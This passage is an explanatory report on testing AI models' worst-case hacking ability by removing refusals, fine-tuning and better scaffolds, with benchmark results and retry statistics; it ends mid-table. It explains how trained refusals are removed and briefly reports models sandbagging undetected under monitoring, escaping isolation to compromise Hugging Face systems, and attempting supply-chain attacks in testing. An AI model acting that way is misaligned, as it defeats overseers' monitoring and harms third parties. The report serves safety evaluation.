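# Fine-tuning AI models for hacking to measure their worst-case capability, and the hazards of doing so

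## Why a hacking test of the released model can understate the risk

Large language models can write software, and the same ability helps them find and exploit flaws in other people's software. Developers therefore usually measure how well a new model can hack before they release it, by counting how many security tasks with checkable answers it solves. The score depends a good deal on which version of the model they test. They can test the model exactly as customers will receive it, or they can first change it as a capable attacker might, with more training, better tools and repeated attempts. An upper-bound evaluation tests the changed model to find the most that such an attacker could get it to do. Elicitation is any effort to bring out a model's full ability on a task, whether by prompting, tools or training.

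### Weights, training and refusals

A model is stored as a very large file of numbers, called parameters or weights, that determine how it turns input into output. A saved copy of the weights is called a checkpoint. Some developers keep the weights on their own servers and sell access over the internet, so customers can send text and get text back without getting the file. Others publish the file, and anyone can then download, run and modify the model, which is called an open-weight model. Someone who steals the weights of a closed model can also run and modify it.

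Modifying a model mostly means fine-tuning it, that is, training the finished model further on a narrower set of examples or tasks. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns by imitation. For example, a trainer might collect written solutions to security puzzles and adjust the model's weights until it tends to produce similar text. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a puzzle many times without being given a solution, a program checks which attempts worked, and training makes the steps in the successful ones more likely. A model that imitates people may miss methods that suit it better than they suit people, such as trying hundreds of small variations. Reinforcement learning can teach the model such methods, but only if it happens to try them.

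Developers use the same techniques to teach refusal. A commercial model will normally decline if a user asks it to break into a hospital's network. The model learned this habit in training and stores it in the same weights as everything else it has learned, so further training can remove it. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025), an OpenAI paper, cites research from 2023 onward that removed refusals from open-weight models in this way. Developers often make a version that does not refuse harmful requests, called a helpful-only model, for their own tests.

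A model behind a plain chat window can only produce text. To run commands, it needs a scaffold, the software that passes its commands to a computer, returns the results, keeps notes and lets it continue for many steps. In one trial from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), experts ran the model inside Codex, the company's software for coding agents, with web access and up to 64 helper agents. The experts supervised it but could not offer ideas. After 29 hours it had a working attack on one build of a widely used browser, and 12 hours later it had one on the official release.

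### Puzzles and simulated networks

Many hacking tests use capture-the-flag (CTF) challenges, a format borrowed from human competitions. The organiser prepares a target and hides a short string in it, the flag, which a player can read only after breaking in. The target might be a toy website whose login form mishandles unusual input, with the flag on the administrator's page. A program can grade the result by checking whether the player has the string.

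These tests quickly become too easy for new models. GPT-5 scored 27% on one of OpenAI's CTF exercises in August 2025, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% that November, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). These are two different models, so the increase does not measure the effect of modifying a single model. By September 2026 OpenAI had retired its internal CTF test because scores had saturated. Some of the replacements still use a flag but make it harder to reach. ExploitGym, for instance, has 869 challenges built on known software flaws. The model has to run its own code on the target to fetch a freshly generated flag, and a separate judge then checks that it used the intended flaw.

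A cyber range, which is a simulated network of several machines, is closer to a real intrusion. An attacker might gain a foothold on one computer, find a password there and use it to reach the next. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a range called "The Last Ones", a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, finishing in 3 of 10 attempts and averaging 22 steps. The next best, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. When AISI reported these runs, its ranges had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so finishing one is weaker evidence that a model could break into a defended network.

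If a model succeeds in three of ten attempts at a cyber range, evaluators can count the range as solved or report a 30% success rate. They often report pass@k, the share of tasks that a model solves at least once in k attempts, which can be much higher than the average success rate. When the security company Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra on ten long attack scenarios, the model solved nine at least once, but its average success rate was 59%. Pass@k is the better guide to the risk from an attacker who can retry unnoticed, while the average is better when the first failure would alert the victim.

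### What the released model's score leaves out

If a developer tests the model exactly as it will ship, the score depends on both how often the model agrees to try the hacking tasks and how often it succeeds when it tries. An attacker who has the weights can change both.

Refusals alone can lower a model's score substantially. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 48.44% on a test of spotting errors in laboratory procedures, and 63.46% after adjusting for refusals. Such adjustments are imperfect because nobody knows how the model would have done on the questions it declined. Testing a helpful-only version measures this more directly. On one biology test, the released version of OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss scored zero because it refused to comply, while the copy that Wallace and colleagues retrained before the release did better than human experts.

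Removing refusals brings out only the skill the model already has. An attacker can also train the model on hacking tasks and put a better scaffold around it, and an evaluator can't work out how much that adds by correcting the released model's score. Sometimes modification adds very little. On two biology prediction tests in the GPT-6 Astra system card, the helpful-only version scored 0.45 on one and 0.35 on the other, while the best score from any other version of the model was 0.42 on the first and 0.40 on the second. The ordinary score may therefore be about right, but an evaluator can find that out only by making the modified version and testing it.

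The gap matters less for a model that stays on its developer's servers, because an attacker has to get past more than the model's refusals. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) lists trained refusals, classifiers that screen traffic, and offline detection of abuse, and the company can tighten all of these when somebody finds a way round them. Someone who downloads a model's weights faces only the refusals, and can train them away.

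If a developer learns a month after release that retraining makes the model dangerous, it can delete the model from its website, but the copies people have already downloaded will keep working. Wallace and colleagues call testing only the released version the "one key flaw" in earlier assessments of open-weight models. Because developers can do so little after release, they also give extra weight to marginal risk, meaning what a release adds to what attackers can already do with existing tools.

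Open-weight models are close enough to the best closed models that this problem needs attention now. They trailed by 6 to 10 months in AISI's internal evaluations in 2025, and the institute later found a narrower gap. It cautions that these results do not predict whether open models will match more recent jumps in hacking ability, such as Mythos Preview's.

### Two purposes of elicitation

Evaluators use fine-tuning and scaffolds to answer two quite different questions, and a result that settles one may say little about the other.

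The evaluator's team stands in for human attackers to estimate what they could do with the model. If the team has at least as much skill, time, data and computing power as the attackers, its best result is a reasonable upper bound on theirs. A hundred full-time specialists probably outdo any lone criminal, but they do not outdo everyone who will tinker with a published model over the following years, using methods that nobody has invented yet. A developer who still controls the weights can repeat the test as methods improve and restrict access if the results worsen. After publication, the developer can still repeat the test but can do very little about a bad result.

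A test can also understate what the model might do by itself in conditions the test did not cover. For example, a model might do badly on an exercise in evading surveillance but evade it well when running a company's real servers. In the exercise, it may have imitated what a person would write in reply to such a request instead of working out the best approach. It may also have been sandbagging, which means deliberately underperforming on a test. An accurate result then depends on more than the evaluators' skill. Training removes sandbagging if the model also holds back on the training tasks, if holding back lowers its reward there, and if the training process corrects the behaviour. A model that holds back only on a single crucial task could continue to do so if that task is absent from the training set.

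There is some evidence for this, though so far it comes from staged conditions. When OpenAI pushed GPT-6 Astra to evade its monitors, the model could deliberately underperform without being detected. The result doesn't show whether the model would ever do so unprompted. In its safeguards for Astra, OpenAI also planned separately for malicious people using the model and for the model taking unauthorised actions.

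### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

A score is useful when someone has decided in advance what it should trigger. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two capability levels that call for stronger safeguards. It concerns severe harm, defined as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses.

OpenAI rates a model High in cybersecurity if it removes bottlenecks to attacks at scale. The model could do this by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or by automating the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in real operations. OpenAI then requires stronger security controls, safeguards against misuse before outside release, and safeguards against the model's own misbehaviour before large-scale internal use.

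Critical is a much higher level. A model with tools reaches it if it can find flaws that the software's maker does not yet know about and build working attacks on them, called zero-day exploits, of every severity, in many hardened critical systems, without human intervention. A model also reaches it if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a high-level goal. Safeguards then become compulsory during development, whether or not OpenAI plans a release, and the framework called for a halt to further development until the company had specified those safeguards.

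Both definitions concern what a model can do with tools, so refusals don't affect whether it meets them. OpenAI therefore aims to test a version that almost never refuses, using the best available scaffolds. It also aims to match its effort to the access attackers will have, which includes fine-tuning the model if it plans to release the weights. Even then, it treats the result of any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what may emerge in real use.

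The levels quickly came into practical use. In August 2025, Wallace and colleagues wrote that existing frontier models were solidly below High in cybersecurity. OpenAI deployed the first model it treated as High in February 2026. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical for Astra, and it made the designation on 1 September. GPT-6 Cyber, a model for vetted security customers, has since received the same rating, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber With 'Critical' Cybersecurity Rating*. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI promised to revise the framework.

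### How the practice began

In 2023 and 2024, developers who wanted to see what a model could do without refusals mostly tested helpful-only versions, with limited fine-tuning at most. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, published in December 2023, set out the company's process for tracking and evaluating catastrophic risks. Assessments of open-weight models were less thorough. Google and Meta estimated the possible harms of their 2024 Gemma and Llama models from how often the released models refused unsafe prompts. OpenAI's revised framework of April 2025 tied the depth of testing to the access attackers would have. That August, Wallace and colleagues published their study of gpt-oss, which named the method malicious fine-tuning (MFT). MFT means training a model as an attacker would in order to measure its worst-case capability, and it includes both removing refusals and training for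 skill in a dangerous field.

### The dilemma

To measure the worst case reliably, an evaluator has to remove the model's refusals and train it in hacking, as an attacker would. Anyone who stole the resulting checkpoint would have a model better at hacking than the released one, without needing the money and expertise to make it themselves. The testing itself can also go wrong. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* reports that in 2026, OpenAI models running with reduced safeguards, so that evaluators could see their full hacking ability, got past their isolation and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An evaluator can reduce these dangers by doing less, for example by removing the refusals but skipping the training in hacking. The resulting copy would do less harm if stolen, but the evaluator would have to guess how much an attacker's training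 would have added.

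## Choosing the attacker the test stands in for

An evaluator who sets out to measure the worst case has to decide whose worst case to measure. A bored teenager and a foreign intelligence service can download the same open-weight model, and they will get very different results from it. An upper bound therefore exists only relative to an attacker, whom evaluators can describe by a budget of money, skill, data and time. The bound is the best score that any procedure within the budget can reach. If S(p) is the model's average score after procedure p, then for a budget B:

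U(B) = the largest S(p) among all procedures p that cost no more than B

A procedure includes everything the attacker does to the model and around it, such as removing refusals, training it for a month or building a new scaffold. Evaluators observe only the scores of the few procedures they tried, and apart from lucky runs, the best of those scores is at most U(B). A published "upper bound" is therefore a lower bound on U(B), and how close it comes depends on how well the evaluators searched for procedures.

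Even a tiny budget can change the score. In *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) gave a hypothetical attacker eight hours on one H100, an Nvidia chip for training and running AI models, at a cost of less than $36. The attacker could not bring in outside knowledge or a stronger model. An open-weight model initially solved 58% of 36 puzzles from a high-school competition, and the attacker could raise that rate by more than 40% in relative terms. The gain was largest for an attacker who could retry. Because the 40% figure compares success within several tries with success on one, an attacker with a single attempt should expect less. On the other hand, Wei and colleagues write that they "only scratch the surface" of what a real attacker could change.

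How often an attacker can retry depends on the target. An attacker studying a copy of a program on their own machine can start again as often as they like, but one guessing passwords at a login page that locks accounts after a few failures has to spend the budget on preparation before the attack begins. Whoever commissions a test should therefore specify the kind of target along with the budget.

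### Four attackers

The least capable attacker worth testing for is a novice who downloads an open-weight model after somebody else has removed its refusals. The novice spends a few dollars and does no training.

Until recently the novice could not do much. RAND, an American research organisation, gave people the chatbots of August 2025 and eight hours, and they almost never solved its harder CTF challenges. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, used Sonnet and Opus 4.6 to solve each of the same challenges in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The prompts contained no meaningful security knowledge, and a person stepped in only when a process hung. Those Claude models are closed, but CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, rates GLM-5.2, an open-weight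 model from the Chinese company Z.ai, about level with Opus 4.6 at hacking. An evaluator can stand in for the novice with little more than a version of such a model without refusals and a scaffold that anyone can install.

A criminal group has more money and a strong reason to spend it, since ransomware alone brings in an estimated billion dollars or more a year. But the criminal use of AI documented so far mostly involves little or no training. *From Billion-Scale to Million-Scale Language Models* (Hortea, Romano and colleagues, 2026) cites an investigation that found criminals mainly use uncensored models or trick public AI services, most often OpenAI's, into helping. Soon after GLM-5.2 came out in June 2026, hackers on Russian-language forums were discussing how easily they could get it to help with hacking, according to the consultant Jason Baker in GuidePoint Security's *China's new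 open source model accelerates AI hacking threat*. He added that many of the AI-made exploits and malware found in real use were not very good yet. In July, the security company Sysdig reported the first ransomware attack carried out entirely by an AI agent, according to Fortune's *Hugging Face turns to Chinese open source AI* (2026).

There is much less public evidence of criminals training their own models on hacking tasks. This is only weakly reassuring, because such training would take place on private machines. It also doesn't necessarily require an expert. In one method that Wei and colleagues tried, the model practised on puzzles and then trained on its own successful attempts, of which there were only 33. An evaluator standing in for a criminal group should probably allow some simple training like this.

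A company or state with its own training staff can do much more. It can build practice targets, run reinforcement learning for weeks and work out why a run failed. OpenAI did this kind of work for defenders, and reports in *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows* that GPT-5.6-Cyber beat GPT-5.6 Sol at finding previously unknown flaws because of its specialised training. A state's hacking agency might also have records of its own operations to train on, which an outside evaluator would struggle to match. Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker with training expertise and a large computing budget when they tested gpt-oss.

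Someone who steals closed weights starts from a better model than anyone can download, but needs enough hardware to run it and may not have the developer's scaffold. A group that is good at breaking into companies may not be good at training models, so the evaluator has to estimate the two skills separately. Criminals have already targeted model files for extortion, which doesn't require them to run the model. Sysdig found a later version of the same ransomware that went after trained models on company networks. Such models are expensive to replace and may have no backup.

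These attackers can also help one another. If a well-funded group trains an open-weight model for hacking and posts the result, every novice can use it without paying for the training. Z.ai has already done something similar openly. It trained GLM-5.3 for security work, and Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that it delayed publishing the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the safeguards.

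A test that stands in only for the novice is too weak for an open-weight release. The novice's score is still worth reporting beside the score after serious training, because it shows a decision-maker what very many people could do right away. The score after training shows what a few could do, or what many could do later if someone shares the trained copy. For a closed model, the thief is the attacker who matters most when the developer decides how well to guard the weights.

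### What a million dollars buys

Suppose the attacker has one million dollars. In mid-October 2026, an index of actual rentals put the price of an H100 at $2.74 an hour, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). If all the money goes on chips, the attacker gets:

$1,000,000 ÷ $2.74 ≈ 365,000 GPU-hours

That is enough to run 1,000 chips for 15 days. At the median advertised price of $3.53 per GPU-hour, the same money buys about 283,000 GPU-hours, or 12 days on the same number of chips.

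Even the larger figure overstates the training the attacker can do, because people and data also cost money. If those take half the budget, about 182,000 GPU-hours remain at the lower price. This is still more than 20,000 times what Wei and colleagues allowed their attacker, but the score will not rise in proportion. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models on two cyber ranges and found that each tenfold increase in the computing power used during the attack improved performance by roughly the same amount. AISI saw no plateau, so an evaluator who stops at a particular budget can't assume that spending more would add nothing.

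The attacker could also spend the money on attempts. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a long run on a simulated corporate network cost an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro, an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Half a million dollars would buy about 11,000 such runs with GLM-5.2, or 420,000 with V4-Pro. An attacker with this much money is unlikely to run short of attempts and more likely to lack people who know how to train a large model, so a budget alone doesn't describe an attacker well.

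### What attackers can already download

The result also depends on the model the attacker starts with. In July 2026, AISI estimated that the best open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind the best closed ones at hacking. It measured the lag by finding an earlier closed model with a similar score and comparing release dates.

AISI tested the models on 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each. The tasks range from 18 that suit a technical person with little security experience to 8 that need a specialist with ten years or more. At every level of difficulty, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6, which was released four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro did about as well as Opus 4.5, released five months before it. AISI also ran the models ten times on "The Last Ones", a 32-step cyber range with about 20 machines that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. There, GLM-5.2 got about as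 far as Opus 4.5, a model nearly seven months older, and DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was not among the best closed models even when it came out. AISI gives the range results less weight because it has only a few ranges.

The open-weight models were also much cheaper. On tasks that both models solved every time, GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task and Opus 4.6 cost $15.17. DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28, compared with $12.50 for Opus 4.5. These figures use the developers' advertised prices. AISI ran the open-weight models through other providers, so its actual costs may have differed.

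AISI did no special elicitation and thinks it probably underestimated the open-weight models slightly. That seems fair for an attacker who uses a model without further training. If the attacker trains the model on hacking tasks, the underestimate could be much larger and the lag correspondingly shorter.

Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, soon overtook GLM-5.2. CAISI (2026) and AISI tested Kimi K3 together and published the results on 23 July, four days before the deadline Moonshot had set for releasing the weights. One test, ExploitBench, measures how far a model gets towards a working attack using each of 41 known flaws in the software that runs web-page code in the Chrome browser. Kimi K3 scored 32%, GLM-5.2 scored 24%, and the leading US models averaged 76% (The Decoder, *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*). Kimi K3 never reached the most serious stage, in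 which the attacker can run any code on the target. The leading US models reached it on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

Kimi K3 did better than GLM-5.2 on "The Last Ones", reaching step 17 on average compared with step 11. It finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts, and its own safeguards did not stop it from attempting any part of the attack. The leading US models reached step 28.5 on average. The testers had switched off the safeguards around those models, so their scores also roughly indicate how capable a stolen model would be before the thief did any training.

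Kimi K3's weakness at writing exploits may partly reflect its training data. The Decoder suggests that Moonshot may have trained it largely on the output of Anthropic's Claude, which would contain little advanced hacking because Anthropic blocks such requests. This is speculation based on a US official's accusation that Moonshot copied from Anthropic's models. If it is right, an attacker could train Kimi K3 on the missing material, and its score as released would be a particularly poor guide to what it could do afterward. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* found a similar mixture of strength and weakness: the model was more reliable in long attacks than earlier open-weight models, but it had no verified solutions on the company's hardest set.

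By November, a test by the evaluation company Vals suggested a much smaller gap. Vals built two simulated company networks and compared a DeepSeek model with a version of GPT-6 Sol that OpenAI offers only to approved security customers. According to Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top*, a Romanian summary of Wired's report, the OpenAI model met about 81% of the objectives and the DeepSeek model 73%. In the harder scenario, where the model had to break into one company to reach another, the OpenAI model met 27 of 31 objectives and the DeepSeek model met 21. An attempt cost $2 to $3 with the DeepSeek model and $17 to $46 with GPT-6 Sol.

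The security company A Security got an even more favourable result for open-weight models that month, in a test using flaws it had planted in specially built web applications with firewalls and other defences. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test* reports that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93% of the flaws in every run, more than any of the five closed models from Google, OpenAI and xAI. GLM-5.3 averaged 86%, as did the best closed model. All the models tested used A Security's own scaffold, and none were Anthropic's.

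These results don't necessarily conflict, because attacking a modern browser is a different task from finding a way through a company's network or web applications, and several months of model releases separate the July and November tests. A single figure for the lag can therefore mislead an evaluator concerned with an attacker who has a particular target. For ordinary company networks, the evaluator should assume that downloadable models are already close to the best closed ones. The evidence of a gap is better for browser exploits, though it dates from July.

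There is also evidence from real systems. The security start-up Tenzai came first in a three-month contest on HackerOne, a platform that rewards people for reporting flaws. Metz, in *A hacking competition shows the power of China's approach to AI*, reports that Tenzai used Z.ai's open-weight models to look for flaws in the networks of banks, airlines, government agencies and other organisations. SBS's *중 개방형 AI모델 쓴 보안업체, 해커 경쟁서 1위* identifies the model as GLM-5.2. The ranking is good evidence of what a skilled company can do with weights that trailed the best closed models by months, but little evidence of what a novice could do, because it also reflects Tenzai's staff and software.

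### Why the bound ages

A model's weights stay the same after release, but attackers' tools and methods improve, so a bound on the model's capability that was accurate on release day will later be too low. In *Harnesses and post-training close the open-weight bug-finding gap*, Vincenzo Iozzo found that open-weight models trailed Anthropic's Opus on the harder programs he tested, and that a good scaffold closed most of the gap. GLM-5.1 matched Opus throughout. It has the same base model as the earlier GLM-5, and its improvement came from later training, which anyone with GLM-5's weights and enough skill could have attempted.

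New models can also make old ones more useful. In *DeepSeek v4 thinks different, which increases open-weight hacking capabilities*, Lebovic (2026) compared two open-weight models, GLM 5.1 and DeepSeek v4 Pro, on ten simulated break-ins. DeepSeek v4 Pro was the weaker hacker by itself, but it approached the problems differently, and the two models achieved more together than either did alone. An evaluator who tested GLM 5.1 before DeepSeek v4 Pro came out could not have included that combination.

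Falling prices have a similar effect. The eight GPU-hours that Wei and colleagues priced at just under $36 in 2025 would cost about $22 at the October 2026 rental price, although the two prices come from different kinds of supplier. An attacker with a fixed budget can therefore buy more GPU time each year without learning anything new.

An evaluator can allow for some of this by setting the attacker's deadline a year or two after release and leaving a margin for methods that appear by then. Nobody has a reliable way to size that margin, so the report should at least give the date of the test and list the tools and training methods used. Other evaluators can then retest the same weights when better tools or methods appear, and warn network defenders if an old model has become more dangerous.

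## How training and tools raise a model's hacking score

After choosing an attacker, the evaluator tries to find the highest score that attacker could reach. The evaluator can remove the model's refusals, give it better tools and more time, let it retry each task, train it to imitate successful attempts, or train it by reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check. These methods are listed roughly from least to most expensive, though many retries can cost more than a small amount of training.

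Each method addresses a different cause of failure. A model may refuse a task, run out of time, choose the wrong approach on its first try or lack the skill altogether. An evaluator who doesn't know which of these is causing the failures can spend a lot of money on the wrong method.

### What ExploitGym measures

Several of the most useful comparisons come from one test, *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026), which collects 898 known flaws in real software. Of these, 520 are in ordinary programs such as video and encryption tools, 185 in V8, which runs web-page code in the Chrome browser, and 193 in the Linux kernel, the core of that operating system. OpenAI used a version with 869 flaws for GPT-6 Astra.

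The model receives the program, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it. That input may only crash the program, and the model has to develop it into an attack that runs code with privileges an outsider shouldn't have. Because the testers identify the flaw for the model, the score is a poor measure of whether the model could have found it.

In the main runs, Wang and colleagues switched off the standard defences against such attacks and gave each model one attempt of up to two hours per task. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 tasks and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on 120. When the team turned the defences on and reran the solved tasks, Mythos Preview succeeded on 45 and GPT-5.5 on 21.

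Scores from different versions of the test aren't comparable. GPT-5.5's 120 successes amount to 13% of the tasks, but OpenAI reported 25.95% for the same model in June 2026, according to Neowin's *OpenAI's new GPT-5.5-Cyber tops Claude Mythos 5 in vulnerability benchmark*. GPT-5.5-Cyber, a version for vetted security customers, scored 39.5% that month. By August OpenAI had moved to a new implementation of the test. The next model in the line, GPT-5.6-Cyber, scored only 32.1%, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026), even though it did better than GPT-5.5-Cyber when OpenAI ran both on the new version.

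### Removing refusals

A refusal counts as a failure, so a helpful-only version of a model scores higher only if the ordinary version was refusing tasks it could have solved. Sometimes there are few such tasks. In the ExploitGym runs, GPT-5.4 refused 36 tasks even though OpenAI had switched off the filters around it. It solved 54 of the other 862, or about 6%, and at the same rate it would have solved about two of the 36 it refused.

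The filters themselves made a far bigger difference. When Wang and colleagues turned OpenAI's standard filters back on, GPT-5.5's successes fell from 120 to none. The filters stopped 88.2% of the attempts before the model ran any commands, and in the rest the model only examined the target.

OpenAI's specialised security models make it possible to separate a model's willingness to hack from its ability to do so. OpenAI offers them to approved customers through its Daybreak programme, which has two tiers. Daybreak Blue removes the filters around an ordinary model. Daybreak Red provides a model that OpenAI has trained further to refuse less and do better at security work.

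In August 2026, OpenAI gave its models a set of advanced requests, such as bypassing a login, and counted how often they complied. GPT-5.6 Sol, the ordinary model, completed 1.5% of the requests with its standard safeguards and 2.0% through Daybreak Blue, which removes the filters. Removing them made little difference to these results because Sol itself still refused. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI trained from Sol, completed 95.0%.

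The extra training made GPT-5.6-Cyber about 60 times as likely to comply with a sensitive request, but its exploit score was less than two percentage points higher than Sol's. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that Sol scored 30.3% on ExploitGym without its production safeguards. GPT-5.6-Cyber scored 32.1%. Even that small difference is uncertain, because the figures come from separate announcements and OpenAI had lifted the usual six-hour limit for Sol.

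The contrast was greater in the next generation. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber To Find And Fix Security Flaws* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra refused every task on a test called RemoteExploitBench when used through Daybreak Blue, while GPT-6 Cyber, which OpenAI trained from Astra, completed 95%. Because Astra refused every task, its score of zero is not evidence about its skill. GPT-6 Cyber failed only one task, so the test probably has about 20.

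Removing refusals may not raise the score of a model that gives up early. Claude Opus 4.7 solved 7 ExploitGym tasks, while the older Opus 4.6 solved 15. Wang and colleagues found from the records that Opus 4.7 often stopped early after concluding that the flaw could not be exploited. A helpful-only version might well do the same. Wei and colleagues addressed this in their own scaffold by removing the command that let the model give up.

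### Better tools and more time

Tools and time raise a model's score when it could solve a task but the test set-up stops it. OpenAI built a small test from 20 serious V8 flaws in Chrome releases from June to August 2026, partly because models might have learned about older flaws in training. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 5.5% under a limit of 300 turns, where a turn is one exchange between the model and its tools. No attacker would have imposed that limit, and OpenAI calls the score an artefact of it. OpenAI reports that Sol scored 11.5% in a run that hit fewer limits.

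How much extra time raises a hacking score depends on the model. Wang and colleagues let two models work on each ExploitGym task for up to six hours. Opus 4.6 reached about 15 successes within half an hour and then made almost no progress. Mythos Preview was still adding successes well after two hours and showed no clear plateau. An evaluator can plot successes against time for any model, and if the line is still rising at the end, the time limit has held the score down.

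Wei and colleagues raised the maximum number of turns from 10 to 30 on three sets of CTF challenges. The success rate rose, but the gains shrank as the limit increased. The model often got stuck repeating the same command, and long attempts could exceed its context window. A better scaffold could break these loops or summarise earlier steps, but it can't supply an idea the model lacks unless it also gives the model somewhere to look one up.

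Of their five methods, Wei and colleagues got the largest gain on their small budget from having the model revise its own instructions. After a failed attempt, the model read the record and added advice to the task description before trying again. This took one extra call to the model per attempt and worked better than simply retrying.

They also had the model redesign its scaffold, including how it planned and when it used tools. It found versions that worked better than the original, without any change to its weights. Progress was erratic, though, because the only feedback on each new design was a noisy success rate on practice puzzles.

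An attacker can also combine models, as Lebovic did. Between them, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 solved 186 ExploitGym tasks, 29 more than Mythos Preview did alone. Both models solved only 91 of the 186. An evaluator who tests such a combination has to decide how much of the result to attribute to the model being assessed. Wei and colleagues avoided this by ruling out such combinations, so their result is easier to interpret but gives a less complete picture of what an attacker would do.

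### Repeated attempts

Language models usually choose their output partly at random, so two attempts at the same task can go in different directions. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of solving each task in a set, and that the attempts are independent. It fails a single attempt with probability 0.95 and fails 20 in a row with probability 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. Therefore:

pass@20 = 1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

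Now suppose that the model has a 10% chance on half the tasks and no chance on the rest. Its average is still 5%, but retrying helps only with the first half:

pass@20 = ½ × (1 − 0.9²⁰) + ½ × 0 ≈ 44%

| Attempts per task | 5% chance on every task | 10% on half, none on the rest |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 5 | 23% | 20% |
| 20 | 64% | 44% |
| 100 | 99% | 50% |

An evaluator couldn't tell these cases apart with a single attempt per task. Given 100 attempts per task, the model solves nearly every task in the first case but at most half in the second. How much retrying helps depends on how the model's chances of success vary across tasks, which can't be seen from the average score.

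In practice, a model's chance of success can vary widely between tasks. SRE-Bench tests whether a model can work out what a program does without seeing its source code. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol solved 55.9% of the tasks in one attempt and 68.7% within four. If Sol had had a 55.9% chance on every task, it would have solved about 96% within four attempts, so it must have had very little chance on a large share of them. GPT-6 Astra solved 88.0% in one attempt and 99.2% within four, so a more skilled model could solve most of the tasks that Sol failed in four attempts.

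To estimate pass@k, evaluators usually run more than k attempts and work out how often a random selection of k would include a success. If n attempts at a task produce c successes, the estimate for that task is:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. For example, if 3 of 12 attempts succeed, there are 495 ways to choose four attempts, and 126 of them contain no success. The estimate of pass@4 is therefore 1 − 126/495, or about 75%. The evaluator then averages the estimates over all the tasks.

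Wei and colleagues used 12 attempts per task by default. That is enough to compare methods, but not enough to show that the model can't solve a task. If the model's true chance of solving a task were 22% per attempt, it would fail all 12 attempts about one time in 20. The formula would then give the task a score of zero for every k, although an attacker who kept trying would probably solve it soon.

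Small samples are a particular problem on cyber ranges because each attempt takes a long time. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol completed AISI's "The Last Ones" in 7 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 2 of 10. With only ten attempts, GPT-5.5's true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 56%. At the observed rate of 20%, it would have an 89% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts, about the same as Sol's chance in two attempts at its observed rate. At 3%, GPT-5.5's chance in ten attempts would be only about one in four.

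Retrying requires a target that allows another attempt and an attacker who can tell when an attempt has worked. Wei and colleagues point out that success is usually easy to recognize in hacking, because the attacker either gets access or doesn't.

Some headline scores already include retries. Astra's 100% score on ExploitBench combines its results from five attempts at each flaw, according to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*. An evaluator who applied the pass@k formula to such a score would count the retries twice.

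### Training on successful attempts

Supervised fine-tuning on successful attempts can make the model regularly use a method that it previously used only occasionally. It also gives the model practice with the scaffold, which may stop it from failing tasks because of badly formed commands.

Wei and colleagues tried the version that takes the fewest resources, in which the model is trained only on its own output. Their 33 training examples came from a single run through 54 practice puzzles. On 36 test puzzles from the same competition, the trained model did better than the original, whether each had one attempt or several. The result doesn't show that the improvement would carry over to a different kind of target.

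Training the model on the same attempts for longer further raised its single-attempt score on the practice puzzles, but made its attempts more alike. Over many attempts, this version did worse than the less-trained one on both the practice and new puzzles. An evaluator should therefore save several checkpoints during training and measure each with one attempt and with many, because the best checkpoint for an attacker with one chance may not be the best for an attacker with a hundred.

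Two studies from Amazon used more examples and took them from stronger models. In the first, Zhuo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Cyber-Zero*, trained open-weight models on simulated attempts at CTF challenges, without running any of the challenges. They then tested the models on 323 real ones, with a single attempt at each. The results for Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model with 32 billion parameters from the Chinese company Alibaba, were:

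| Test | Challenges | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| InterCode-CTF (high school) | 91 | 65.9% | 82.4% |
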